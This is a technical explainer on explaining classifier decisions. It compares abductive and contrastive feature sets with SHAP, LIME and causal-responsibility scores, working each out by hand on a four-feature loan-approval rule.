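# Feature relevance scores and symbolic explanations of model decisions

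## Symbolic explanations, feature scores and a loan rule to compare them on

In explainable AI, feature relevance scores and symbolic explanations are two ways to explain why a machine-learning model gave a particular output for a particular input. A relevance score is a number for how much one feature of the input counted, such as 0.4 for income or 0.1 for savings. A symbolic explanation is a set of features, such as income and collateral, whose values together guarantee the decision or whose change could overturn it. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) calls the first approach feature attribution and the second feature selection. Scores are much more common in practice, mainly because of SHAP, a software package that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. Symbolic explanations come from a smaller line of research in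 logic and automated reasoning. Researchers in that line began to check the scores against their own sets of features and found that the two often disagreed.

### A classifier and a loan rule

A classifier takes a fixed list of features, each with its own range of possible values, and assigns a class to every combination of those values. N = {1, …, n} denotes the features, X the set of all possible inputs, and f the function that the classifier computes. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) calls a pair (v, c) an instance, where v = (v₁, …, vₙ) is a particular input and c = f(v) is its class. An explanation is local if it concerns one instance, and global if it concerns a class as a whole. For example, "This lender refuses everyone without an income" is a global explanation of refusals, while an explanation of why the lender approved a particular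 applicant's loan is local.

The running example is a lender's rule with four yes-or-no features:

f(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) = x₁ ∧ (x₂ ∨ (x₃ ∧ x₄))

Here ∧ means "and", and ∨ means "or". Feature 1 is income, feature 2 collateral, feature 3 savings and feature 4 a clean credit record. A feature is 1 if an applicant has it, and an output of 1 means approval. So the lender approves anyone who has an income and either collateral or both savings and a clean record. The applicant has all four, so the instance is ((1, 1, 1, 1), 1). The rule approves five of the sixteen possible applicants: the four with income and collateral, and the one who has everything except collateral.

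Nobody needs a theory of explanation for a rule this short. Its merit is that a reader can check every set and every score by hand, and can form an opinion beforehand of how the numbers ought to come out. (Most people will probably want income on top, collateral next, and savings level with the clean record.)

### Sets that guarantee the decision

Why did the lender approve? "Because the applicant has all four" is true but wasteful, since less would have done. A sufficient set is a set of features which, fixed at the instance's values, guarantees the same decision whatever the other features are. In logic, a set S ⊆ N is sufficient for the instance (v, c) when

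∀x ∈ X: (xᵢ = vᵢ for all i ∈ S) → f(x) = c

Most papers call such a set a weak abductive explanation, or WAXp. The condition covers every input in X, including combinations of values that rarely occur.

Under the loan rule, having a feature never hurts an applicant, so the worst case for a set is an applicant who has only the features in that set. The set is sufficient if the rule outputs 1 for that applicant. For example, {1, 2} is sufficient because someone with only income and collateral gets 1 ∧ (1 ∨ 0) = 1, but {1, 3} is not, because someone with only income and savings gets 1 ∧ (0 ∨ (1 ∧ 0)) = 0. Five of the sixteen subsets are sufficient, and all of them include income: {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3}, {1, 2, 4}, {1, 3, 4} and {1, 2, 3, 4}.

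Some of these sets contain unnecessary features. For example, {1, 2, 3} does not need savings, because {1, 2} is already sufficient. An abductive explanation (AXp) is a sufficient set that would no longer be sufficient if any feature were removed. It is also called a prime-implicant explanation or a sufficient reason. The loan instance has exactly two AXps, {1, 2} and {1, 3, 4}. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) read each AXp as a rule. Here the rules are "if income and collateral, then approve" and "if income, savings and a clean record, then approve".

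The survey *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) points out that every superset of a sufficient set is itself sufficient. Checking that a sufficient set is minimal therefore only requires trying to remove each feature on its own, not testing every smaller subset. An explanation can be found the same way, by starting with all the features, going through them in some order, and dropping each one whose removal leaves a sufficient set. On the loan instance, the order 1, 2, 3, 4 keeps income, drops collateral, and keeps both savings and the clean record, which gives {1, 3, 4}. The reverse order drops the clean record and the savings, which gives {1, 2}. The applicant's explanation therefore depends on the order in which the software happened to go through the features.

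Symbolic explanations can help even with models that people regard as self-explanatory. The same survey gives the example of a decision tree for tic-tac-toe positions in which the path to one output tests five squares. The explanation needs only two of them, the top-right and the bottom-right, because they guarantee that output.

### Sets whose change can overturn it

A disappointed applicant asks a different question. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, contrast "Why did I get the loan?" with "Why didn't I get the loan?", and answer the second sort of question with a contrastive explanation (CXp): a minimal set of features whose change, with all others held fixed, can alter the decision. Leaving minimality aside, the condition on a set Y ⊆ N is

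∃x ∈ X: (xᵢ = vᵢ for all i ∉ Y) and f(x) ≠ c

Losing income alone would overturn the applicant's approval, so {1} is a contrastive explanation. Losing collateral alone would not, because income, savings and a clean record are enough for approval. Losing savings, the clean record or both would not overturn it either, as long as the applicant keeps the income and collateral. Losing collateral together with either savings or the clean record would overturn it, so {2, 3} and {2, 4} are also contrastive explanations. Every other set of features that can overturn the approval contains one of these three sets.

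| Set | Kind | Reading for the approved applicant |
|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} | abductive | income and collateral guarantee approval |
| {1, 3, 4} | abductive | income, savings and a clean record guarantee approval |
| {1} | contrastive | without income, refusal |
| {2, 3} | contrastive | without collateral and savings, refusal |
| {2, 4} | contrastive | without collateral and a clean record, refusal |

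The abstract of the 2020 paper speaks of changes that guarantee a different prediction, but the formal definition only requires that some change to the features in Y produces one. In the survey's decision list, a chain of if–else rules, one feature has three possible values. Changing it from 2 to 1 flips the class and changing it from 2 to 0 does not, but the feature still counts as a contrastive explanation. The definition also holds all other features fixed, so a change that flips the prediction may no longer do so if another feature changes too. In their 2026 paper, Ignatiev and colleagues take the function (x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ x₃ at the input (1, 0, 0), where the output is 0 and both {2} and {3} are contrastive explanations. Setting x₃ to 1 changes the output whatever the values of x₁ and x₂, but setting x₂ to 1 changes it only if x₁ stays at 1. They also define a stronger notion that guarantees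 a different prediction by listing the features to change, their new values and the features that must stay fixed.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model err. In *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Marques-Silva (2026) identifies contrastive explanations with adversarial examples in which the size of a change depends on which features differ.

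### Why each kind of set determines the other

The complete list of either kind of explanation determines the complete list of the other. A hitting set of a collection of sets shares at least one element with each of them, and it is minimal if removing any element would break that property. Ignatiev and colleagues showed in 2020 that the abductive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive ones, and vice versa.

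If the features in a set S are fixed and the rest can vary, the decision can still change exactly when some contrastive explanation lies wholly outside S. If the decision can't change, S is sufficient. So S is sufficient exactly when it shares at least one feature with every contrastive explanation, and the minimal sets that do this are the abductive explanations. The converse follows in the same way. Changing the features in a set Y can alter the decision exactly when the features outside Y are not sufficient, which means that Y shares at least one feature with every abductive explanation. The minimal sets that do this are the contrastive explanations.

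Ignatiev and colleagues proved it differently. They treated "the input has these values" and "the output is not c" as a contradictory set of constraints. Abductive explanations are then the minimal groups of feature values that still contradict "the output is not c", and contrastive explanations are the minimal groups whose removal ends the contradiction. Raymond Reiter had shown in the 1980s, in work on diagnosing faulty systems, that each group in one such family is a hitting set of the other family.

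The algebra of the loan rule shows the duality. The rule can be written as a list of alternatives, (x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ (x₁ ∧ x₃ ∧ x₄), which are the two abductive explanations. It can also be written as a list of requirements, x₁ ∧ (x₂ ∨ x₃) ∧ (x₂ ∨ x₄), which are the three contrastive explanations. An applicant must meet every requirement, so failing one is enough to break the rule. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) uses this in a method for trees, which writes the tree as a list of requirements, keeps only the parts of each requirement that the instance satisfies, and discards any resulting set that contains another. This produces all the contrastive explanations in polynomial time, which no comparable method does for all the abductive ones. The abductive explanations can then be derived from the contrastive ones by computing hitting sets. Finding a smallest hitting set is NP-hard,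 meaning that no known algorithm is fast in every case, but according to *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023), this route is often faster than searching directly for the smallest explanation.

One consequence of the duality comes up again and again in the dispute about scores. Suppose feature i belongs to an abductive explanation S. Without i, the set S is no longer sufficient, so it misses some contrastive explanation that it used to hit, and that contrastive explanation must contain i. The same argument works in the other direction. Hence a feature appears in at least one abductive explanation if and only if it appears in at least one contrastive explanation, and such a feature is logically relevant. (The literature mostly says just "relevant", which invites confusion with the everyday word.)

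All four features are logically relevant to the approval, but relevance depends on the instance, so a different applicant can have a different list. The lender refuses an applicant who has collateral, savings and a clean record but no income. For that refusal, {1} is the only abductive explanation and the only contrastive explanation. Collateral, savings and the clean record are therefore logically irrelevant to it, although all three appear in the lender's rule. Huang and Marques-Silva give a similar example with the function (x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ (¬x₁ ∧ x₃), where ¬ means "not". At the input (1, 1, 1), every feature is logically relevant. At (1, 0, 1), the only abductive explanation is {1, 2}, so feature 3 is logically irrelevant.

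### Why people want numbers as well

Symbolic explanations come with guarantees, but scores are still useful, partly because one instance may have many explanations and a single one leaves out information. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (Biradar, Izza and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with its own loan rule, which approves applicants who are over 20 and borrowing for education, or have a credit score above 700, or hold more than 50,000 in the bank. An applicant who meets all of these conditions has three abductive explanations: age with purpose, credit score alone, and bank balance alone. If the lender gives only the first, the applicant learns that age and purpose were enough, but not whether the credit score played any part or mattered more than age. It arguably did matter more, because it was sufficient by itself.

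Giving the reader the full list solves this when there are three explanations, but three hundred are too many. Consider a rule that approves anyone who meets at least ten of twenty criteria, and an applicant who meets all twenty. Every choice of ten criteria is an abductive explanation, so there are 184,756 of them. Yet the twenty criteria simply count equally, and twenty equal scores would show this at a glance. In *From SHAP Scores to Feature Importance Scores*, Létoffé, Huang and colleagues (2024) concede that the need to summarise explanations for human decision-makers is a weak point of the symbolic approach, and that selecting sets does not by itself rank features. Biradar and colleagues credit Audemard and co-authors with the proposal to pick a single explanation according to the reader's preferences, but this still leaves the omitted features unranked.

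Summaries also lose information. Four scores for the loan applicant cannot show that savings help only with a clean record, or that the two together can replace collateral. A score can only summarize the sets, or some other fact about the model, well or badly, and opinions differ on which fact it should summarize.

### Cooperative games and the Shapley value

Most of the competing scores are based on cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide what a group achieves among its members. A cooperative game is a pair (N, v), where N is a set of players and v, the characteristic function, gives every coalition S ⊆ N a real number v(S), its worth, with v(∅) = 0. For a classifier, the players are the features, and a coalition is a set of features fixed at the instance's values.

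Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 a way of dividing v(N) among the players. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, later described a player's share as the "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". "At random" has a particular sense here. The players arrive one at a time, all n! orders are equally likely, and each player receives the amount by which the coalition's worth rises on their arrival. The Shapley value is the average of that amount over all the orders. For a given player i and a given coalition S without i, the members of S can arrive first in |S|! orders, and the players after i in (n − |S| − 1)! orders. Collecting terms gives the formula that Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *The Shapley Value*, use in their lecture slides:

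φᵢ(v) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], with the sum running over all S ⊆ N∖{i}

With four players, as in the loan rule, each coalition S has a weight of 1/4 if it has zero or three members and 1/12 if it has one or two. Coalitions with one or two members each get less weight because there are more of them.

In a textbook example of the formula, Ann owns a left glove, and Bob and Carol each own a right glove. A pair is worth 1, and unpaired gloves are worth nothing. Ann completes a pair whenever she does not arrive first, which happens in four of the six possible orders of arrival, so her value is 2/3. Bob completes a pair only in the order Ann, Bob, Carol, and Carol only in the order Ann, Carol, Bob, so each of them gets 1/6.

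Shapley's division is the only one that satisfies the following four axioms:

- Efficiency: the players' values add up to v(N).
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them receive the same value.
- Dummy player: a player who adds nothing to any coalition receives 0.
- Additivity: if a game's characteristic function is the sum of two others, v + w, each player's value in it is the sum of that player's values in v and in w.

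The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Shapley value* lists three axioms instead of four, as Shapley did, because its efficiency axiom already covers dummy players. That axiom requires any coalition containing every player who makes a difference to share exactly its own worth, so a dummy added to such a coalition gets nothing. Of the four axioms, additivity is the hardest to motivate for explanations, since it compares the game being explained with other games that may be of no interest. *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) partly addresses this concern by showing that the axioms determine the value of a game v even if they are imposed only on games built by adding and subtracting v's subgames. These subgames are the games v induces on smaller sets of players.

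These axioms determine how to divide the worth of coalitions once v is given, but they don't constrain v itself. A glove has a market price, but the designer of a score for a classifier must decide what a set of fixed feature values is worth. In their 2026 overview, Létoffé and colleagues note that the Shapley values are unique for a given characteristic function and that a different function gives different values. (Strictly, two games can share the same values by coincidence.) They attribute what they regard as SHAP's errors to its characteristic function and keep Shapley's formula unchanged. The four axioms therefore cannot settle a disagreement between two scores that both use the formula.

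In the loan rule, the value of the coalition of income and savings depends on which game is used. SHAP sets a coalition's value to the model's expected output with those features fixed. If each remaining feature is as likely to be present as absent, the value here is 3/4, because three of the four applicants with income and savings get their loan. (The empty coalition then has value 5/16 instead of 0, and the features' scores add up to v(N) − 5/16.) Létoffé and colleagues favour an alternative that gives a coalition 1 if it is sufficient and 0 if it is not, in line with the power indices that voting theorists use to measure a voter's influence. Income and savings are not sufficient, so their value is 0. Adding the clean record makes approval certain, which raises the coalition's value by 1/4 in the first game and by 1 in the second, a difference that arises before Shapley's formula is applied.

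## SHAP scores as shares of the model's expected output

A lender who knew nothing about an applicant would naturally forecast the rule's output to be its average over all possible applicants, which is 5/16. For the applicant who has all four features, the output is 1, which is 11/16 above the average. SHAP scores divide this difference among the four features according to how far each moved the output from the average.

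### The case for starting from the average

The idea is older than the SHAP software. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, objected to methods that changed one feature at a time and measured how much the prediction changed. Their example is the expression 1 OR 1. Hiding either value alone leaves the result certain to be 1, so such a method gives both values a score of zero. In the loan rule, it would credit only income and give collateral a score of zero, the same as an irrelevant feature such as the applicant's shoe size.

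SHAP measures how much the model's expected output changes when only some feature values are known, and does this for every subset of the features. For example, suppose the model computes x OR y, both inputs are 1, and each input was equally likely to be 0 or 1. The expected output is 3/4 when both values are unknown and 1 when at least one is known. The two values contribute equally to this increase of 1/4, so each gets a score of 1/8.

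A second argument starts from linear models, for which statisticians already had a way to score features. *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2013) uses the model f(x₁, x₂) = 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 4, with both features spread evenly between −1 and 1. At the input (1/2, 1/3), the first feature adds 1 to the output and the second subtracts 1. Each contributes 0 on average, so their scores are 1 and −1. In general, a feature with coefficient βᵢ gets the score βᵢ(xᵢ − E[Xᵢ]), which is its contribution at its present value minus its average contribution. SHAP scores agree with this formula for linear models with independent features, and extend it to models whose features interact.

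Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, came to the same scores from another direction. They noticed that six existing methods all explained a prediction as a sum, with a base value plus one number for each feature present. They then set three conditions on such a sum:

- Local accuracy: the base value and the numbers add up to the model's output.
- Missingness: an absent feature gets 0.
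- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before, whatever other features are present, its number does not fall.

Only Shapley values meet all three properties. Lundberg and Lee took the model's expected output as the base value, so that the scores "explain how to get from the base value" to the actual output. Their theorem, like Shapley's axioms, does not specify which characteristic function to use. They chose the expected output for a practical reason, because most models cannot process an input with missing values, and averaging over those values is a reasonable substitute.

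Lundberg and Lee also asked people to divide the credit in two stories. In one, given to 52 people, three men answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly and won $5, a dollar for each correct answer by the best of them. Shapley's formula gives the men $3, $2 and nothing. In the other, given to 30 people, a sickness score was 5 with either fever or a cough but only 2 with both. People's answers agreed much better with SHAP than with its competitors. This is modest evidence, and it mostly supports the formula, because both stories make it fairly obvious what happens when a man or a symptom is absent. With a loan application, there is much more to decide about how to treat a missing income.

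### The calculation on the loan rule

The SHAP score of a feature is its Shapley value under the characteristic function

v(S) = E[ f(x) | the features in S have the instance's values ]

For the loan rule, let each feature be present or absent with probability 1/2, independently of the others. If only the savings are known, for example, the lender approves when the applicant has an income (probability 1/2) and at least one of collateral and a clean record (probability 3/4), so v({3}) = 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8. The table shows v for all sixteen coalitions, with each coalition that lacks income paired with the same coalition plus income, to show how much income adds. The weights come from Shapley's formula for four players.

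| Features already known | v without income | v with income | Gain | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 5/16 | 5/8 | 5/16 | 1/4 |
| collateral | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/12 |
| savings | 3/8 | 3/4 | 3/8 | 1/12 |
| clean record | 3/8 | 3/4 | 3/8 | 1/12 |
| collateral, savings | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/12 |
| collateral, clean record | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/12 |
| savings, clean record | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/12 |
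| all three | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

If we multiply each gain for income by its weight and group the products by row size, the total is 5/64 + 5/48 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 83/192.

The same sixteen values give the other scores. Collateral adds 3/16 when nothing else is known, 3/8 when only income is known, 1/8 when only savings or only the clean record is known, and 1/4 when income and one of those two are known. It adds nothing once savings and the clean record are both known. Its score is 3/64 + 5/96 + 1/24 = 27/192. Savings add 1/16 when nothing else is known, 1/8 when only income or only the clean record is known, 1/4 when both are known, and nothing once the collateral is known. Their score is 1/64 + 1/48 + 1/48 = 11/192, and the clean record has the same score by symmetry.

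In decimals, income scores 0.43, collateral 0.14, and savings and the clean record 0.06 each. The total is 132/192 = 11/16, which is the whole gap between 5/16 and 1. (Subtracting 5/16 from every value would give the empty coalition the 0 that a cooperative game requires, and leave the gains unchanged.)

These fractions are also probabilities. Suppose we pick one of the sixteen possible applicants at random and change their features to match the real applicant's, one at a time and in random order. With probability 5/16, the lender would have approved them before any change. Otherwise, approval comes at some step and then stays, because under this rule matching another feature never turns an approval into a rejection. The probability that approval comes at the income step is 83/192. It is 27/192 for the collateral and 11/192 each for the savings and the clean record.

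Štrumbelj and Kononenko derive the scores in another way, which shows how overlapping features lose credit. They assign each subset of features an interaction, which is the change in expected output that its smaller subsets don't account for, and divide it equally among the features in the subset. Savings and the clean record each raise the expected output by 1/16 alone and by 3/16 together, so their interaction is +1/16. Collateral raises it by 3/16, both alone and together with savings, so the interaction between collateral and savings is −1/16. The score for savings is therefore raised by their need for a clean record and lowered because collateral can replace them.

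### What the scores offer

Because the scores always add up to the full difference between the output and the average, a reader can compare them across applicants and models on one scale. A score's sign shows whether the feature raised or lowered the output. For an applicant who has everything except an income and is refused by the lender, the score of income is −83/192 because the missing income lowered the output. The sign depends on which output the analyst chose to explain, so scores for "refuse" instead of "approve" would all have the opposite sign.

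The signs of the scores are useful when the evidence is mixed. Štrumbelj and Kononenko explain predictions for a passenger on the Titanic, an adult woman travelling third class. One simple model put her chance of survival at 67%, compared with 32% for passengers in general. Being female counted strongly for survival, while being in third class and, slightly, being an adult counted against it. According to the scores, a neural network gave her a lower chance because it penalised third class much more. An abductive explanation lists what guarantees an outcome, but doesn't show the evidence against it.

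SHAP scores also work for numerical outputs, where sufficient sets can be unhelpful. In the linear example above, the two scores of 1 and −1 cancel, so the output equals the average, 4. The only set of features that guarantees an output of exactly 4 contains both features, so it gives little information about either one.

Finally, computing the scores only requires running the model on chosen inputs, so the same procedure can explain quite different models. On a dataset of animals, Štrumbelj and Kononenko explained why two models had classified the same animal as a bird. A decision tree had relied only on the animal's feathers, while a random forest (a large collection of trees) had also relied on its two legs and its lack of teeth and hair. Proving that a set of features is sufficient, by contrast, generally requires either the model's internals or a check of every input with the same values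 for those features.

Some evidence suggests that such numbers help people. Štrumbelj and Kononenko gave 122 computer science students a few inputs with a model's predictions and asked them to predict its output on new ones, first without feature scores and then with them. The students' errors were significantly smaller with the scores, even in the groups that got a different task the second time. Because the scores always came second, practice may explain part of the gain. The study also compared the scores only with no explanation, not with another kind of score.

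### What the scores do not tell

SHAP scores do not show which sets of features are enough to guarantee a decision. For example, a committee of three passes a motion by majority, and a hallway light is on when an odd number of its three switches are up. If all three members vote yes and all three switches are up, every member and every switch has a SHAP score of 1/6, because each system outputs 1 for half of its eight possible inputs and its three features play identical roles. But any two yes votes guarantee that the motion passes, while all three switch positions are needed to guarantee that the light is on.

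A SHAP score measures a feature's contribution relative to the model's expected output, not how much the output would fall without the feature. Income scores 0.43, but the output for an applicant who lost it would fall from 1 to 0. Létoffé and colleagues, who criticize SHAP scores, explain the difference in terms of voting. They say the scores overlook whether a feature is critical, meaning that a sufficient set of features would stop being sufficient without it. A proponent could accept this description. The disagreement is over whether it makes the scores misleading, especially when a logically irrelevant feature gets a nonzero score.

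The scores also describe the model rather than the world. In one test, Štrumbelj and Kononenko trained a model on purely random data. It learned patterns that did not exist, and the scores reflected them. They consider revealing such patterns the purpose of an explanation method. Sarpong and Commey (2026) add in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that most such scores are not causal effects unless certain assumptions hold about how the data arose, and that researchers rarely state those assumptions.

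### The distribution behind the average

Computing the average output requires a distribution over inputs, but defining a sufficient set does not. If every applicant had an income, the loan rule's average output would be 5/8, and income would score 0 because knowing that an applicant had one would not change the average. The score would change even though the rule and the applicant stayed the same.

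Proponents have averaged over the unknown features in different ways. In 2010, Štrumbelj and Kononenko treated all combinations of values as equally likely, to avoid assuming in advance which values matter. Lundberg and Lee used the expected output given the known values, so that knowing someone's income also changes what one expects their savings to be. Sarpong and Commey point out that averaging over the unknown features separately and averaging over them given the known ones are guaranteed to give the same result only if the features are independent, as they are in the loan calculation. In *Causality-based Explanation of Classification Outcomes* (2020), Bertossi, Li and colleagues argue that a good explanation to a bank's customer should reflect typical customers, but acknowledge that in practice the analyst has only a sample of them.

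### Exact scores and software estimates

The model, the instance and the distribution together determine the exact SHAP score, which could be 83/192, for example. The SHAP software often shows users an estimate of this score.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko proposed estimating the scores by sampling the steps that lead from a random applicant to the real one. To score income, their method draws a random order of the features and a random applicant, then gives that applicant the real applicant's values for every feature that comes before income. It records the output with the drawn applicant's own income and again with the real applicant's, takes the difference, and averages the differences over many draws. The loan rule has 24 orders and 16 applicants, which makes 384 equally likely draws, of which 166 give a difference of 1 and the rest 0. A run of 100 draws could easily put income at 0.38 or 0.48.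 Štrumbelj and Kononenko calculated that bringing 99% of estimates within 0.01 of the exact score takes at most about 65,000 draws per feature, however many features there are. In their experiments, about a thousand draws per feature already gave a reasonably low error.

The software can also skip the sampling. SHAP's *Exact explainer* goes through every coalition, and the documentation recommends it for models with fewer than about 15 features that differ from the background data. Its scores are exact only for the background data the user supplies, because SHAP averages over that data. It would return the fractions above if the background were all sixteen possible applicants. Using a hundred past customers instead would define a somewhat different game, and the explainer would return the exact Shapley values of that game.

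SHAP's *API Reference* lists many other explainers, including several approximate ones, a wrapper for LIME and one that returns random numbers. *Shapley Values* (2025) notes that TreeSHAP, a fast method for tree models, usually gives different results from the sampling methods. "SHAP values" in an applied paper can therefore mean scores computed in different ways. The critics' main counterexamples concern the exact scores, so drawing more samples would not answer them.

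### How LIME differs

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME a year before SHAP. LIME also gives each feature a number, but gets it by fitting a simple model near the instance. It switches off random groups of features, such as words in a text or patches of an image, and records the model's output each time. It then fits a linear model to these outputs, giving more weight to variants closer to the original and using only a limited number of features. The linear model's coefficients serve as the explanation. In one test, LIME showed that a classifier that told texts about Christianity from texts about atheism with 94% accuracy relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject.

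LIME's scores need not add up to any particular difference in the model's output. They also depend on how the user defines closeness and how many features the linear model may have, so the loan rule has no single set of LIME scores. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model is highly non-linear even close to the instance, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

The two methods are nonetheless closely related. Lundberg and Lee proved that a linear fit of this kind returns the exact Shapley values if it covers every coalition, has no limit on the number of features and uses one particular set of weights. With four features, each coalition of one or three gets a weight of 1/4 and each pair 1/8, while the fit must match the empty and full coalitions exactly. LIME gives more weight to variants close to the original, whereas these Shapley weights are the same for nearly empty and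 nearly full coalitions. Kernel SHAP, the software's general-purpose estimator, runs this regression on a sample of coalitions.

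## Responsibility scores from actual causality

Scores from actual causality are based on what would have happened without a given feature, which SHAP scores do not measure. They grade the feature by how much else would have to change before it decided the outcome.

Biradar, Viswanathan and Zick (2021) motivate this approach with a simple example in *Model Explanations via the Axiomatic Causal Lens*. An algorithm approves applicants who have a credit score above 700 and more than $3,000 in the bank, and it rejects someone with a score of 750 and $2,500. This applicant failed only the balance requirement, so citing the balance explains why the rejection happened and what would have prevented it.

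There is also some evidence that people assign responsibility in roughly this way. The survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes an experiment with a triangle-counting game. A modified version of the causal definition below predicted participants' judgements better than either a simple counterfactual model or a model based on how far off each player's count was. The experiment concerned people rather than input features, so it supports these scores only by analogy.

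### From votes to database queries

The simplest test for a cause is whether the outcome would have happened without it. This test fails when an outcome has more causes than it needs, as with 1 OR 1. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* gives the example of an election that Mr. B wins by 11 votes to 0. He would still win if any one vote changed, so no vote passes the test, even though the votes clearly produced the victory.

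In 2001, Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed getting around this by testing a candidate cause under a contingency, a hypothetical change to other facts. If five of the other voters had chosen the opponent, Mr. B would have won 6–5, and the vote in question would have been decisive. Each of the eleven votes is therefore an actual cause of the victory. The contingency must leave the outcome unchanged as long as the candidate cause keeps its actual value.

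Halpern and Pearl's definition also accounts for the steps between cause and outcome. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Both count as causes if the model records only who threw, but Billy does not count if it also records whose rock hit the bottle, because his never did.

Chockler and Halpern turned this yes-or-no concept into a degree. If N is the smallest number of changes that makes the outcome depend on a candidate cause, the cause has responsibility 1/(N + 1). Each vote has responsibility 1/6 in the 11–0 election and 1/501 in a 1001–0 election, while each winning vote in a 6–5 election has responsibility 1. A low score therefore mostly indicates redundancy. The definition ignores intentions and the alternatives open to a person, so it does not measure moral responsibility.

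Researchers applied responsibility to databases before they applied it to classifiers. *The Causal-Effect Score in Data Management* (Azúa and Bertossi, 2025) cites 2010 work by Meliou and co-authors that scored the rows of a database by their responsibility for a query's answer. The hypothetical change is usually the deletion of a row. *Attribution-Scores and Causal Counterfactuals as Explanations in Artificial Intelligence* (Bertossi, 2023) works through an abstract example that could arise at a bank. Suppose the bank has flagged accounts a, b, c and d, and has records of payments from c to b, from a to d and from b to a. The query checks whether any flagged account has paid another.

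The answer is yes. Deleting only the flag on b does not change it, because a still paid d. If the bank first deletes the flag on a, the answer is still yes because c paid b, but deleting the flag on b then changes it to no. The flag on b therefore has responsibility 1/2. The record of the payment from b to a has responsibility 1/3, because two other deletions must come first, one to break each of the other pairs.

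A query like this is a classifier whose yes-or-no features record whether each row is present and whose class is the query's answer. In 2020 Bertossi and colleagues extended responsibility to classifiers in general. As Azúa and Bertossi stress for databases, causality here means that an output depends on an input inside the computer, and does not refer to the causal structure of the outside world. For example, the claim that income caused an approval is about the lender's rule.

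### Responsibility in the loan rule

A feature is a counterfactual cause of a classifier's decision if changing that feature alone can alter the decision. A feature is an actual cause if changing it can alter the decision after some set of other features, possibly empty, has been changed without altering the decision. Such a set is called a contingency set. The causal responsibility of an actual cause is 1/(1 + |Γ|), where Γ is its smallest contingency set. Any other feature has responsibility 0.

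Losing the income alone overturns the approval, so income needs no contingency and has responsibility 1. Collateral is not decisive by itself but becomes so once the applicant loses the savings. Savings and the clean record each become decisive once the collateral is lost, so all three features have responsibility 1/2. Income cannot serve as a contingency for any of them, because losing it already overturns the approval.

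| Feature | A smallest contingency set | Causal responsibility | COUNTER | RESP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| income | none needed | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| collateral | savings | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| savings | collateral | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |
| clean record | collateral | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 |

The last two columns contain the averaged scores defined below, computed with each feature equally likely to be present or absent. Unlike SHAP scores, these numbers aren't shares of a fixed total. The four responsibilities add up to 5/2, which has no particular meaning.

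These definitions treat the classifier as a single step from features to class, so they lose the part of Halpern and Pearl's definition that ruled out Billy as a cause. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank that checks credit scores only for men and rejects everyone else. Alice, a woman with bad credit, applies and is rejected. The bank never looked at her credit, so intuitively her gender was the cause. A full causal model can represent this by holding fixed the fact that she never failed a credit check. But scores that use only the model's outputs cannot distinguish gender from credit. From the outputs, an analyst can learn only that the bank approves men with good credit and nobody else. Each feature becomes decisive once the other has changed, so each has responsibility 1/2.

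### Averaging over the values a feature could take

A yes-or-no feature can be changed in only one way, but when a feature has more than two possible values, a single unusual one can make it look decisive. Bertossi and colleagues imagine a bank that has refused a customer a loan. Among millions of earlier customers, one from Luxembourg matched her in everything except place of origin and got the loan. Changing her place of origin to Luxembourg would therefore have reversed the decision, so place of origin has responsibility 1. It is still a poor explanation, because the vast majority of customers who differed from her only in place of origin were also refused.

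Their COUNTER score deals with this by averaging. Code the outcome to be explained as 1 and the alternative as 0. For an input v, the score of feature i is

COUNTER(i) = f(v) − E[ f(x) | xⱼ = vⱼ for all j ≠ i ]

The expectation keeps every other feature at its actual value and lets feature i vary as it does in the population. COUNTER is therefore the probability that a randomly drawn value for the feature would reverse the decision. If place of origin had 100 equally likely values and only Luxembourg would reverse the decision, its score would be 1/100.

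COUNTER is 0 for any feature that cannot reverse the decision alone, including three of the four in the loan rule. The RESP score adds contingencies. Let v′ be the input v with the features in Γ reset to new values w, where f(v′) = f(v). Then

RESP(i, Γ, w) = ( f(v′) − E[ f(x) | xⱼ = v′ⱼ for all j ≠ i ] ) / (1 + |Γ|)

The search for RESP(i) starts with the empty Γ, for which the formula is just COUNTER. If the result is 0, the search tries every Γ with one feature, then every Γ with two, and so on, stopping at the first size that gives a nonzero result. The score is the largest value at that size. For collateral, the empty set gives 0. Removing the savings first gives (1 − 1/2)/2 = 1/4, because half of the possible values of collateral then lead to refusal. With uniform yes-or-no features, RESP is always half the causal responsibility. Under other distributions, the factor can differ between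 features.

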